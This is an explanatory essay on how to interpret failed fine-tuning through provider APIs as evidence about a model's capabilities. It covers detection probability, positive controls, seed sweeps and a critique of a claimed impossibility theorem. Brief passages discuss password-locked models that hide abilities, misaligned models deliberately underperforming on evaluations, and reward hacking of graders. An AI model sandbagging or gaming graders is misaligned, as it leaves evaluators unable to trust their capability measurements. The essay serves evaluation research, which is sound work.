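# What Failed Fine-Tuning Through an API Shows About a Model's Capabilities

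## How fine-tuning through a provider's interface works and fails

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a relatively small set of examples, usually to make it better at one task. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, have sold it as a service, called a fine-tuning interface, for models whose internals they keep secret. The customer uploads examples and the company trains its model on them, after which the customer can send questions to the new version but cannot inspect or download it. OpenAI launched a self-serve interface for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and according to its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models through it by the following April. OpenAI is now closing the service, and its remaining customers can start new training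 jobs only until 6 January 2027.

Most customers fine-tune a model to make their product behave in a particular way. Researchers also use fine-tuning to find out what a model can do, because asking it to do a task does not always bring out its best performance. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) note in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that major AI developers plan to use fine-tuning this way when they test their models for dangerous abilities. If the fine-tuned model does the task, researchers know it can, but a failure has to be interpreted, and people often conclude that the model cannot do the task.

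### What training changes

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects others, and training adjusts these weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers start with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and learns a broad base of information. They then refine this base model in post-training. A customer's fine-tuning job comes after both stages and usually uses a tiny fraction as much data.

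In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to reproduce. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to each token of a demonstration. It does this by adjusting them to reduce the loss, which for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The loss is 0 when p is 1, about 0.11 when p is 0.9, and about 1.95 when p is one in seven. The loss figure that a customer sees is an average over many tokens.

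Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no demonstrations. The model writes several answers to each question, a grading program scores them, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, this method cannot improve a model that never succeeds at the task to begin with, which is an important limit for research on inability. When every answer scores zero, none is better than the others, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

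Either method can change all of a model's weights or only a small addition to them. The usual addition is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that a large weight matrix W becomes W + BA. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes of 4,096 by 4,096 for W, 4,096 by 8 for B, and 8 by 4,096 for A. Training then changes only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 of the 16,777,216 in W. However, BA can alter the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions.

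That restriction often does little harm. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports results as good as or better than those of full fine-tuning on four models, including GPT-3, where an adapter can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. The adapter's size can still matter. Google Cloud lets customers choose it, and its guide, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, advises that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and longer training.

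### One job from start to finish

The following task and its results are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a model can name the weekday of any date without first writing out its reasoning. Many models could do it if they wrote out intermediate steps before answering, which is called a chain of thought. Asked about 14 March 1962, for example, a model might write that 1 January 1962 was a Monday, that 14 March comes 72 days later, and that 72 days is ten weeks and two days, so the answer is Wednesday.

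She picks 800 dates between 1900 and 1999 and uses a short program to find the correct weekdays. She trains on 600 of them and keeps the other 200 for a held-out test, which uses only items that were not in the training data. She also sets aside another 200 dates from the 2100s. Her training set is large by the providers' standards. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with 50, while Google Cloud recommends at least 100 to 500.

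Each example becomes one line of a text file, with the question as the user's message and the weekday as the model's reply. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* advises customers to write every example in the format they will use later, and to include in each one the instructions that worked best before training.

She uploads the file, names the model to train, and chooses a method and a few settings. For a supervised job, OpenAI offers three settings: the number of epochs, or complete passes through the training data; the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment of its weights; and the learning-rate multiplier, which makes each adjustment larger or smaller than the default. Google offers epochs, the multiplier and the adapter size. Both companies advise customers to use the defaults the first time, and the provider controls the rest of the training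 setup.

Then she waits for minutes or hours. A sample job in OpenAI's documentation, ten epochs on a very small file, took about fifteen minutes. The service returns the training loss and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, along with the same figures for a validation file if she uploaded one. She also receives checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training or at the end. OpenAI makes one after each epoch and keeps the last three. An earlier checkpoint is sometimes better than the last, because a model can improve at first and then overfit, meaning that it begins to memorise its training data.

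Finally, she sends the 200 held-out dates to both the checkpoint and the original model and compares their scores. She has to decide whether to let the trained model reason before it answers. Google Cloud recommends turning reasoning off or keeping it to a minimum, since a model trained on answers without reasoning learns to produce answers without reasoning. That is what this researcher wants to test, but it could be a serious handicap for someone who only wanted correct weekdays.

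With reinforcement fine-tuning, she would have uploaded the questions and a grader that gives one point for the right weekday and none for a wrong one. The method suits this task badly because a blind guess is right one time in seven. OpenAI warns that lucky guesses make the training signal too noisy, because the grader then rewards answers that came from faulty reasoning. It also warns that models can learn to exploit a flaw in the grader, so that the reward climbs while the answers stay wrong. A held-out test with separate scoring would check for this.

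### Five outcomes that go by the name of failure

If the researcher reports that fine-tuning failed, she could mean that the provider rejected the job. The most common cause is a faulty file, and OpenAI then returns an error message that usually identifies the problem. The service can also break down. OpenAI's *Increased errors in fine-tuning models* (2025) records about twenty minutes of errors on 25 June 2025. Other jobs are rejected under the provider's rules. For reinforcement jobs, OpenAI screens the data before training, then tests the finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many answers in any one category fail. A model trained on data about weekdays should pass, but a researcher who studies dangerous abilities may well have her model blocked. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes an automatic pause once a job has cost $5,000, after which the customer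 may resume it or use the latest checkpoint. In all these cases, one has to ask whether the model received the intended training and whether anyone could test the result.

A job can also finish without the training loss falling. If the answers are weekdays and each name is a single token, a model that gives all seven days equal probability has a loss of about 1.95. In this kind of failure, the loss is still near 1.95 after the last epoch, so the model has not learned even the answers it was trained on. OpenAI suggests a higher learning-rate multiplier when training does not seem to converge, and one or two more epochs when the model follows the data less closely than expected. The problem may also be in the examples. If the people who wrote them agreed with one another only 70% of the time, OpenAI does not expect the model to do much better than that. Other settings or cleaner examples might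 therefore have brought the loss down.

It is more puzzling when training loss falls almost to zero but held-out accuracy stays at chance. The researcher counts 31 correct weekdays in 200. Blind guessing would get about 29 right, and any score from 19 to 38 would be consistent with chance. Presumably the model has memorized 600 separate answers without learning a general rule.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two open models on invented facts, then asking them questions that required two of those facts in succession, just as saying where a book's author died requires first knowing who wrote it. All four models recalled the single facts perfectly. They did well on new two-step questions when they wrote out a chain of thought, but no better than chance when they had to answer at once. This result doesn't show whether the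 models were unable to combine facts without writing out the steps or the training had stored the facts in an unhelpful form. The training method can make a difference. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), another way of writing facts into a model raised accuracy on a set of two-step questions from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%.

The dates from the 2100s matter when the model succeeds on items that resemble its training data and fails on items that do not. Suppose it gets 194 of the 200 held-out dates from the 1900s right and none of the 200 from the 2100s. A score of zero is far below chance, which suggests a systematic error. A correct rule for the 1900s, applied to the 2100s without adjusting for the century, gives answers that are all off by exactly four days. The model in this example has learned a real rule that covers too narrow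 a range of dates.

*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) reports results from small networks that researchers trained directly, not through a provider's service. When the number of two-step training sentences doubled from 10,000 to 20,000, one network's accuracy on questions like the training ones rose from between 16% and 25% to 100%. On questions of a different kind, none of the standard networks ever exceeded 7.2%. Interpreting such a result requires specifying which questions count as part of the "task" and asking whether more varied training examples would have produced a more general rule.

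Finally, the model may improve and still miss the researcher's threshold. Suppose she had decided in advance that 95% would count as success, and training raises accuracy from 18% to 88%. Whether this is a failure depends partly on the threshold, so it matters why she chose 95%. It also matters whether the model had stopped improving. OpenAI proposes a rough test: train once on half the data and once on all of it, and expect a similar gain from each further doubling. If 300 examples had given 82% and all 600 gave 88%, then 1,200 might give 94%, and 2,400 might pass. The pattern must break down eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the test helps a researcher judge how close she came.

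Fine-tuning can fail in any of these ways even when the model has the ability in question. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning may never find a good answer to reward, and that supervised fine-tuning may not generalise from its demonstrations or may need more of them than the researcher has. A published account may describe the attempt in only a sentence or two, so a reader may not learn which of the five outcomes occurred. A researcher who concludes "we trained it and it still failed, so it cannot do it" is making a claim about the model that covers procedures nobody ran, based on one procedure and any checkpoints it produced.

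## Lower bounds on capability and claims of inability

Judging a claim like that requires knowing what it means for a model to be able to do something. Greenblatt and colleagues offer an informal definition and say they know of no rigorous one. In their terms, a model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it answers that well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. If the task is to translate single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

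A model can therefore have a capability that nobody has seen, because nobody has found the right prompt. The definition also excludes abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out. Under this definition, whether the original model had the weekday ability depends on whether some prompt would have produced correct weekdays. The researcher who trained the model on weekdays did not test this directly. If she wants to know what a customer could get out of the model by training it, she needs a broader definition that counts training as well as prompting.

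### When a wrong answer counts against a model

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin give a more exact account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". These conditions include the prompt and the method of choosing each output token. An output counts as an attempt if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at the task, which does not require the model to have intentions.

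They suggest testing this by changing the question. If a model is adding when it answers "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that had been told to always output 57, or that had memorised the answer, would get the original sum right but fail this test.

The same test can show that a wrong answer is not an attempt. Suppose one of the researcher's checkpoints answers "Tuesday" to every date. Its answer does not depend on the date, so it is not calculating weekdays, and on this account its wrong answers are no evidence that it would calculate them badly. Her training job failed, but she has not measured the ability. By contrast, the checkpoint whose answers for the 2100s were all four days off gives answers that change with the date, so its errors are failed attempts and are evidence against its ability.

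Harding and Sharadin acknowledge an awkward case, in which a developer has trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. The model seems to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They mention one possible repair, asking whether any action practically available to the model would lead to success.

Under both definitions, a model has a capability if *some* suitable prompt or set of conditions works. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this makes a lack of capability hard to show, because a better prompt may exist that nobody has found. In Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure, the evaluator tries several sets of background conditions and concludes that the model lacks the ability if there is no set that works. The procedure does not address the difficulty, because trying several sets cannot rule out that an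 untried one would work.

### One success against many failures

The asymmetry is easier to see in symbols. Let C be the class of procedures someone is willing to consider, such as all prompts under a certain length or all training jobs under a certain cost. Let score(p) be the model's score on the task after procedure p, and τ the lowest score that counts as success.

- The model can do the task if score(p) ≥ τ for at least one p in C.
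- The model cannot do the task if score(p) < τ for every p in C.

One procedure that reaches τ proves the first statement. The second is an inability claim, and failures prove it only if they cover every procedure in C. The best score anyone has obtained is a lower bound, because the model has been shown to reach it. An upper bound is a level that the model supposedly cannot exceed with any procedure in C.

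"One success" here means one procedure that works reliably, since a single right answer may be luck. If a checkpoint names the correct weekday for 176 of 200 held-out dates, its true accuracy on such dates is probably between about 83% and 92%, so even a lower bound has some statistical uncertainty. A single wrong answer also needs careful interpretation. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faults in reading the answer as possible causes of one failed item, and treats such a failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

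An inability claim becomes testable once it specifies the model, the task, the method and the budget. For example, the weekday researcher could claim that supervised fine-tuning on her 600 examples will not get one dated version of a model to 95% accuracy on held-out dates from the 1900s when it answers without a chain of thought. She could limit the claim to jobs that use a whole number of epochs from one to ten and one of five learning-rate multipliers, which makes fifty possible jobs. If any of them reaches 95%, her claim is false. If all fifty fail, she has nearly proved it, although training involves some randomness and a second run with the same settings might succeed.

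The claim is narrow, however, and doesn't cover 1,200 examples, another way of writing the answers, or reinforcement fine-tuning. If she widens it to any training set of up to 2,400 examples, she can no longer run every job. The wider claim is still testable, because anyone can refute it with one success, but failures can only make it more probable.

Some definitions of inability include a computing budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by how likely a model is to solve them within a fixed budget. Some tasks are reliably solvable, some are solved only some of the time, and some are statistically impossible. A task counts as statistically impossible if its success probability is so close to zero that successes are too rare to matter within the budget. Even 300 failures in 300 independent tries are compatible with a success rate of about 1%.

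A claim of inability that sets no limit on data or computing power is no longer about a particular model. Harding and Sharadin point out that fine-tuning does not differ in kind from training a new model that starts from the old one's weights. With unlimited data and computing power, a customer who could change every weight could turn the model into almost any other network of the same shape. The claim that no amount of fine-tuning would ever work is therefore about the architecture (the network's size and how its parts connect), and experiments on one model cannot establish it.

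### Did training teach the ability or reveal it?

Success after fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because it proves that the model can do the task after that training but not that the original model could. A customer could train a model on all 36,524 dates between 1900 and 1999. If it then answered every question correctly, it might only be looking up answers in the training set, as with the French–English dictionary. Testing on held-out dates rules this out, but the model may still have learned the calendar rule from the 600 examples.

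Greenblatt and colleagues raise the same problem about experiments in which a little fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training. It isn't always clear whether the fine-tuning brings out abilities that the safety training hid or restores abilities that it removed. They avoid this ambiguity in their own experiments by hiding abilities on purpose, so they know the abilities are there.

For other models, the amount of training needed is a clue to what the model could already do. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model because its weights are different. But if it succeeds after very little training compared with what the original model received, they take this as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They also suggest that the computing power needed could measure how hard the ability was to bring out.

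This inference is stronger for some tasks than for others. Each weekday label carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, so 600 labels carry at most about 1,700 bits, or roughly 210 bytes. A program that calculates weekdays can be shorter than that, so the examples could in principle have taught the model the whole rule. But ten correct answers about chemistry could not have taught a model the rest of chemistry, so if it then answers new questions well, most of the knowledge must have come from earlier training.

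*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering (altering the network's internal signals while it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A successful fine-tuning job does not show which was true beforehand, because prompting or steering might also have worked. A customer can try more prompts, but steering requires access to the model's internals, which a fine-tuning interface does not give.

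A company that wants to know whether customers could fine-tune a model to do something needs only one successful job, whether that job taught the model the ability or revealed one it already had. Someone who wants to know what the original model can do has to determine which of the two happened.

### Whether a failed evaluation is weak evidence

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but never upper bounds. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance. More training, new tools or another way of interacting with the model could always make it succeed where it failed before.

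Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, bugs that let a program write data past the memory set aside for it. Project Naptime then tested the same model with a new scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

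The original 5% was a sound lower bound, but reading it as an upper bound would have been wrong by a factor of fourteen. Showing this required no change to the model's weights. The example supports the claim that a low score does not prove inability.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that evaluations "do not provide strong evidence about the lack of capabilities". But a failure can be strong evidence without being proof, if the procedure would very probably have worked on a model that had the ability. Suppose the researcher had run the same training on twenty other models known to be able to calculate weekdays, and it had worked on nineteen of them. A failure on the next model would then be strong evidence that it can't calculate weekdays.

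Their argument does show that evaluators often don't know how likely their procedure was to work. This is a serious problem, and the jump from 5% to 71% is a good reason to distrust a first attempt with a simple scaffold. But we can't infer from one striking case how often such jumps happen, and Barnett and Thiergart mention other benchmarks where the same model's scores rose steadily. Still, the known cases may understate the problem, because there may be better procedures that nobody has found.

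As an exception, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations could in principle assess whether people can misuse an existing model, provided that the evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out its dangerous abilities. Evaluators might have this advantage if they could fine-tune the model and attackers could not. Such an evaluation would in effect give an upper bound on what a limited group of people could achieve by limited means. They doubt that current evaluations meet the condition. They also think meeting it would not help with a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found or deliberately underperform during the tests. Fine-tuning might counter deliberate underperformance where people can supply good examples, but nobody can supply examples of a kind of attack that humans have not discovered.

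### What a proof would require

A proof that covers every possible training job has to be a theorem about what an architecture can compute, whatever its weights. Some such theorems exist for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer produces each token in a forward pass, which runs the input once through the network's layers. The number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the input, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps.

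Computer scientists describe the limit by comparing transformers with circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as inputs get longer, their size grows only polynomially, and their gates can take majority votes. Earlier researchers showed that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one forward pass if its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, concludes that such a transformer cannot decide in a single pass whether two points in a network are connected in general, evaluate arbitrary logical formulas, or check whether a string fits an arbitrary context-free grammar.

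These three limits depend on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems that includes evaluating logical formulas. Most complexity theorists believe the assumption is true, but Guo presents the limits as already proven, regardless of a model's size or training.

The limits also concern inputs of unbounded length. For inputs of any fixed length, a large enough network could store every answer. The theorem therefore does not give a length at which a particular model must fail, and it does not apply to finding the weekdays of 36,524 dates. It also cannot explain every arithmetic failure, since multiplying two whole numbers is in TC⁰.

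A chain of thought lets a model perform more steps in sequence, because each new token comes from another forward pass that reads the tokens already written. The longer the chain, the more steps the model can take. To decide whether two points in a network are connected, for example, it can start at one, write down its neighbours, then their neighbours, and continue until it reaches the other point or runs out of new ones. No single pass has to do the whole search. Proving that a model cannot answer at once therefore does not show that it cannot answer after reasoning, and anyone claiming inability has to specify which they mean.

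These theorems do not show that training will find a solution whenever the architecture permits one, so a customer's training job may fail even when suitable weights exist.

### A proposed theorem about fine-tuning

Guo's thesis also contains a result called the Fine-Tuning Impossibility, which would apply even to models that write out their reasoning. If it were correct, it would be close to what someone needs to prove from a failed training job that a model lacks a capability.

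Guo defines a model's reasoning depth as the number of steps it writes multiplied by its number of layers. The "Deterministic Horizon", written here as h, is the greatest depth at which the chance of an error at each step, given that all earlier steps were correct, stays below one half. Now take problems of some greater depth D, and let A be the original model's accuracy at the horizon. The theorem states that accuracy after any fine-tuning is at most

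A × h/D + O(h/D),

where the last term stands for some constant multiple of h/D. As problems get deeper the bound falls towards zero, however much data or computing power the customer uses.

The theorem assumes that fine-tuning leaves the network's number of layers, width and numerical precision unchanged, which is reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning. It also assumes that any reward signal changes smoothly. Guo makes more demanding assumptions about how errors spread, namely that errors in two parts of the attention mechanism are roughly independent, that certain higher-order effects are negligible, and that errors grow by about the same factor in every layer. The exact rate in the formula also depends on a hypothesis about how networks store information, which Guo acknowledges is unproved.

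The proof has a gap at its first step. Guo shows that the original and fine-tuned models have the same upper limit on how much information they can carry from one layer to the next, and concludes that they carry the same amount and have the same horizon. But two models can share a limit without being equally close to it. An untrained network with the same architecture would probably fail at its first reasoning step, so its horizon would be zero. The horizon therefore depends on the weights as well as the architecture, and fine-tuning changes the weights.

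A later step is the claim that fine-tuning cannot violate the assumptions about errors. But Guo's evidence for the independence assumption comes from comparing weight matrices in twelve trained models, and fine-tuning can change those matrices. The assumption might still hold after fine-tuning, but showing this would require an argument or a new measurement.

The definition of the horizon also does not match its measurement. Guo reports a horizon of about 27 for Llama-2 7B, a model with 32 layers, and treats a task of 12 written steps as safely within it. By the definition, 12 steps in a 32-layer model have a depth of 12 × 32 = 384, and a horizon of 27 would not allow even one step, which has a depth of 32. The measured horizons seem to count something else, such as the length of the problem, so they cannot be used directly in the formula.

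Even if the proof were repaired, it might exclude very little in practice. Guo calculates h/D as about 0.68 for a horizon of 27 and a problem of depth 40. The constant in the last term is unspecified, so the bound could exceed 100% at that depth. In Guo's experiment, fine-tuning a Llama model on 5,000 worked solutions recovered only 3.2 percentage points of accuracy beyond the horizon. That is consistent with the theorem, but as with other failed attempts at fine-tuning, a different training set or method might have done better.

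Guo submitted the thesis in May 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone has independently checked the proof. As it stands, the theorem cannot show that a customer whose training job failed would also have failed with a different job.

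## How much a failed attempt should lower confidence

Because no theorem settles what a failed training job shows, a researcher has to treat the failure as evidence and work out how strong it is. Its strength depends on the detection probability, s, which is the chance that the attempt would have succeeded if the model had the capability. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains that failing to observe an effect can be strong or very weak evidence against a cause, depending on how likely the cause was to produce that effect. Gaps in the fossil record are weak evidence that a species never lived, because fossils form so rarely. Similarly, a failed training job is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the job would probably have failed even if the model had it.

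### The formula

Let p be the probability, before the attempt, that the model is capable. As before, "capable" means that at least one procedure in the class under discussion would reach the threshold. Assume for now that an incapable model never passes. A failure can then come about in two ways. Either the model is capable and the attempt missed it, which has probability p(1 − s), or the model is incapable, which has probability 1 − p. Dividing the probability of a miss by the total probability of failure gives

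P(capable | failure) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

If half of 200 models are capable, p = 0.5. With s = 0.9, training succeeds with 90 of the 100 capable models and fails with the other 10, along with all 100 incapable models. Of the 110 failures, 10 come from capable models, so a model that fails once has a 9% chance of being capable. With s = 0.3, training fails with 70 capable models, and the chance is 70 in 170, or 41%.

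The failure with s = 0.3 lowers confidence by only nine points, whereas a success would have raised it by fifty. This difference is expected from a weak test, because the researcher had only a 15% chance of seeing a success, and her confidence after each outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability, must average to the 50% she started with.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because a failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1 − s. With s = 0.9, even odds become 1 to 10. Someone who was 90% confident beforehand would still be 47% confident after the failure, and someone who began at 10% would drop to about 1%. So two people who agree about every detail of an experiment can still disagree about whether the model is capable. A published account is useful to both if it gives an estimate of s and lets readers use their own p.

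The assumption about incapable models matters little here. If leaked answers let one incapable model in ten pass the test, the 9% becomes 10%.

Which claim the researcher has in mind matters much more, because the same experiment has a different s for each claim. If she tries many learning rates and numbers of epochs with her 600 weekday examples, she would probably find a working supervised job on those examples if one exists, but she could not find a solution that needs 5,000 examples. Her failure may therefore be strong evidence against the narrow claim that her examples are enough, but weak evidence against the broad claim that some kind of fine-tuning would work.

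Some researchers prefer not to draw even a weak conclusion from failure. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a preprint on whether models' explanations of their own behaviour reflect its causes, allows only the verdict "not established" after a negative result. That is sensible when s is small or unknown, but applied to every failure, it would give the same verdict whether s was 0.3 or 0.9.

### Repeating a failed job

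One way to strengthen a weak test is to repeat it. If each run has an independent 30% chance of bringing out the ability, a capable model fails five times in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Starting from p = 0.5, five failures leave a 14% chance that the model is capable.

This calculation requires the runs to be independent, so that one failure does not make the next more likely. Runs of the same setup rarely are, because they share the same examples, way of writing the answers, and hidden provider settings. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists ordinary reasons why supervised fine-tuning might fail. For example, a model might do better with an inhuman strategy than by imitating human demonstrations. That problem would affect every run that uses those demonstrations.

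Suppose there is a 50% chance that the setup has a flaw that makes success impossible, and that without the flaw each run has a 60% chance of bringing out the ability. The chance of success on the first run is still 30%, so one failure still leaves 41%. Further failures have much less effect than before:

| Failed runs | Chance the model is capable, if runs are independent | Chance the model is capable, if runs may share a flaw |
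|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 33% | 37% |
| 5 | 14% | 34% |
| 10 | 3% | 33% |

If the runs may share a flaw, a capable model fails all five with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵, or about 51%. Nearly all of that comes from the flaw, since without it five straight failures would happen only 1% of the time. More runs can reduce that 1% but not the 50% chance of a shared flaw, so the chance that the model is capable stays above one in three however many times the researcher repeats the job.

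A researcher would learn more by changing the setup than by repeating it. If two setups each have an independent 50% chance of a fatal flaw, one failure in each leaves 33% confidence that the model has the capability, slightly less than unlimited failures in one setup would leave. One failure in each of five such setups leaves 14%.

A new setup can usually fail for some of the same reasons as the old one. If a researcher writes her dates in another format but uses the same provider, both attempts depend on the same training method. She learns the most by changing whatever she thinks is most likely to be at fault.

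### Test items are not attempts

Reports of failure often include a large number of test problems, but that number has little to do with s. Suppose a checkpoint solves none of 300 problems that can't be solved by guessing. If its true success rate is r, and the problems are independent, it fails them all with probability (1 − r)³⁰⁰. That probability is 5% when r is about 1%, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the checkpoint's success rate is below about 1%.

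This is an instance of the rule of three: after no successes in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the probability of success is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

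The researcher tested only one checkpoint on the 300 problems. She could test it on 3,000 and lower the limit to 0.1% without learning how a checkpoint from another training job would do. Even for that checkpoint, the limit assumes that the problems are independent. If she had made the 300 by changing the numbers in 30 templates, and the checkpoint solved either every version of a template or none, she would have only 30 independent trials and a limit of about 10%.

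To estimate how often a fine-tuning setup works, an evaluator has to count training jobs. If five independent jobs all fail, the setup's success rate is below about 45% with 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 failures in a row. If the evaluator tested each of the five checkpoints on 300 problems, she could report no successes in 1,500 trials, but she would still have made only five attempts at training.

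An upper limit is also not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be cautious can backfire in later decisions, and that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. For example, after five failures in five jobs, two common neutral priors give average success rates of 14% and 8%. The article recommends using all available information. For a training setup, much of that information has to come from controls.

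### Controls that justify a high detection probability

Some checks test only whether the attempt took place as intended. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines that separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones (METR, 2024). A failure is spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses to answer. METR tells evaluators to fix these failures or count the runs as successes. In the weekday experiment, a checkpoint would fail spuriously if it answered "Wed." and the grader accepted only "Wednesday". METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation when it published them.

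Providers can introduce faults, for instance by running a model at reduced numerical precision. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and reading the transcripts of failed runs. These checks detect a broken test, but a researcher also needs to know whether her training could have worked.

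The most direct way to check the procedure is to run it on a positive control, which is a task the model is known to be able to learn. Suppose other researchers have trained this model to give the day of the year for any date (14 March is the 73rd in an ordinary year). The weekday researcher trains it on 600 examples of that task, again without a chain of thought. If the model learns the task, she can rule out a corrupted file, a faulty grader and a method too weak to teach any calculation of that kind.

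The control should be about as hard as the task. Training a model to answer in capital letters would show only that the fine-tuning job ran. The day-of-year task is better, but it is probably easier than finding the weekday, so the procedure might be strong enough to teach the day of the year but not the weekday. Nobody knows in advance how hard a task is for a particular model, which makes an exact match difficult, but the researcher can instead use several controls of increasing difficulty. METR expects success rates to fall from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest, and treats a low score on easy tasks as a sign that the elicitation has gone wrong.

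A successful control makes failures stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. Suppose that half of the 50% chance of a fatal flaw in the earlier example comes from flaws that would stop any job, and half from flaws that affect only the weekday task. A successful control rules out the first kind, so the chance of a weekday flaw becomes 25% out of the remaining 75%, or one in three. Five failures then leave a 25% chance that the model is capable, instead of 34%.

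Researchers can also apply the procedure to models known to have the ability. METR suggests a reference model such as GPT-4, or a password-locked model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, and *The Elicitation Game* describes others. The share of hidden abilities that training recovers is a direct estimate of s.

Even this estimate may be imprecise. In the earlier example, training worked on nineteen of twenty models known to calculate weekdays. That suggests s = 0.95, so starting from even odds, one failure would leave about a 5% chance that the new model has the ability. But nineteen successes in twenty are also compatible with a true rate of 75%, which would leave a 20% chance. The estimate also assumes that the new model would respond to training much as the others did.

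If a researcher tries three controls and reports only the one that worked, her readers will overestimate s. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the British government's AI Security Institute asks its researchers to report both positive and negative results. The institute does this to avoid duplicated work and improve its methods, but the practice also exposes failed controls. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026), a preprint on testing whether AI systems have acquired new capabilities, reports mostly negative results. It bases its claim that the test can detect a real capability on a positive control, not on the low score.

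#### Checking what the model learned from its training data

The researcher should also test the checkpoint on the training questions. If it gets most of those wrong too, it did not learn most of the training data, and the failure is very weak evidence about the model's capabilities.

A high score rules that out, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, since even a small adapter can easily store 600 weekdays. If the model has only memorised them, she has to ask whether other data would have made the calendar rule easier to learn than a list of answers.

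#### Varying the settings and the random seed

A sweep runs the job with several learning rates and numbers of epochs, which guards against a poor choice of settings if the range is wide enough. If accuracy is highest at the largest learning rate she tried, an even larger one might do better. She should run the same sweep on the positive control, because the whole sweep now counts as one attempt, and s is the chance that it finds settings that work.

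She should also repeat some jobs with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. In the small preprint *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026), three seeds of one experiment gave differences in capability of −0.024, +0.061 and +0.070, so even the direction of the effect varied. Estimating the effect to the intended precision would have taken about 17 seeds, according to the preprint. Other experiments may vary less, but she can't tell from a single run how much the result depends on the seed.

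If she tries many versions and picks the best one on the same items she uses for the final score, that score may be high by chance. If fifty checkpoints guessed the weekdays of her 200 dates independently, at least one would probably score above 38, the highest score consistent with chance for a single checkpoint. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the items into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. Researchers should also record every setting they tried and discarded, so readers can judge how thorough the search was.

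#### Changing how the examples are written

Trying different training settings cannot correct a fault in the examples. The researcher could write her dates as "1962-03-14" as well as "14 March 1962", or ask for a number from 0 to 6 instead of a weekday. A model splits these formats into different tokens, which may make the calculation easier or harder to learn. Rewording the same facts had a large effect in the two-step questions discussed earlier.

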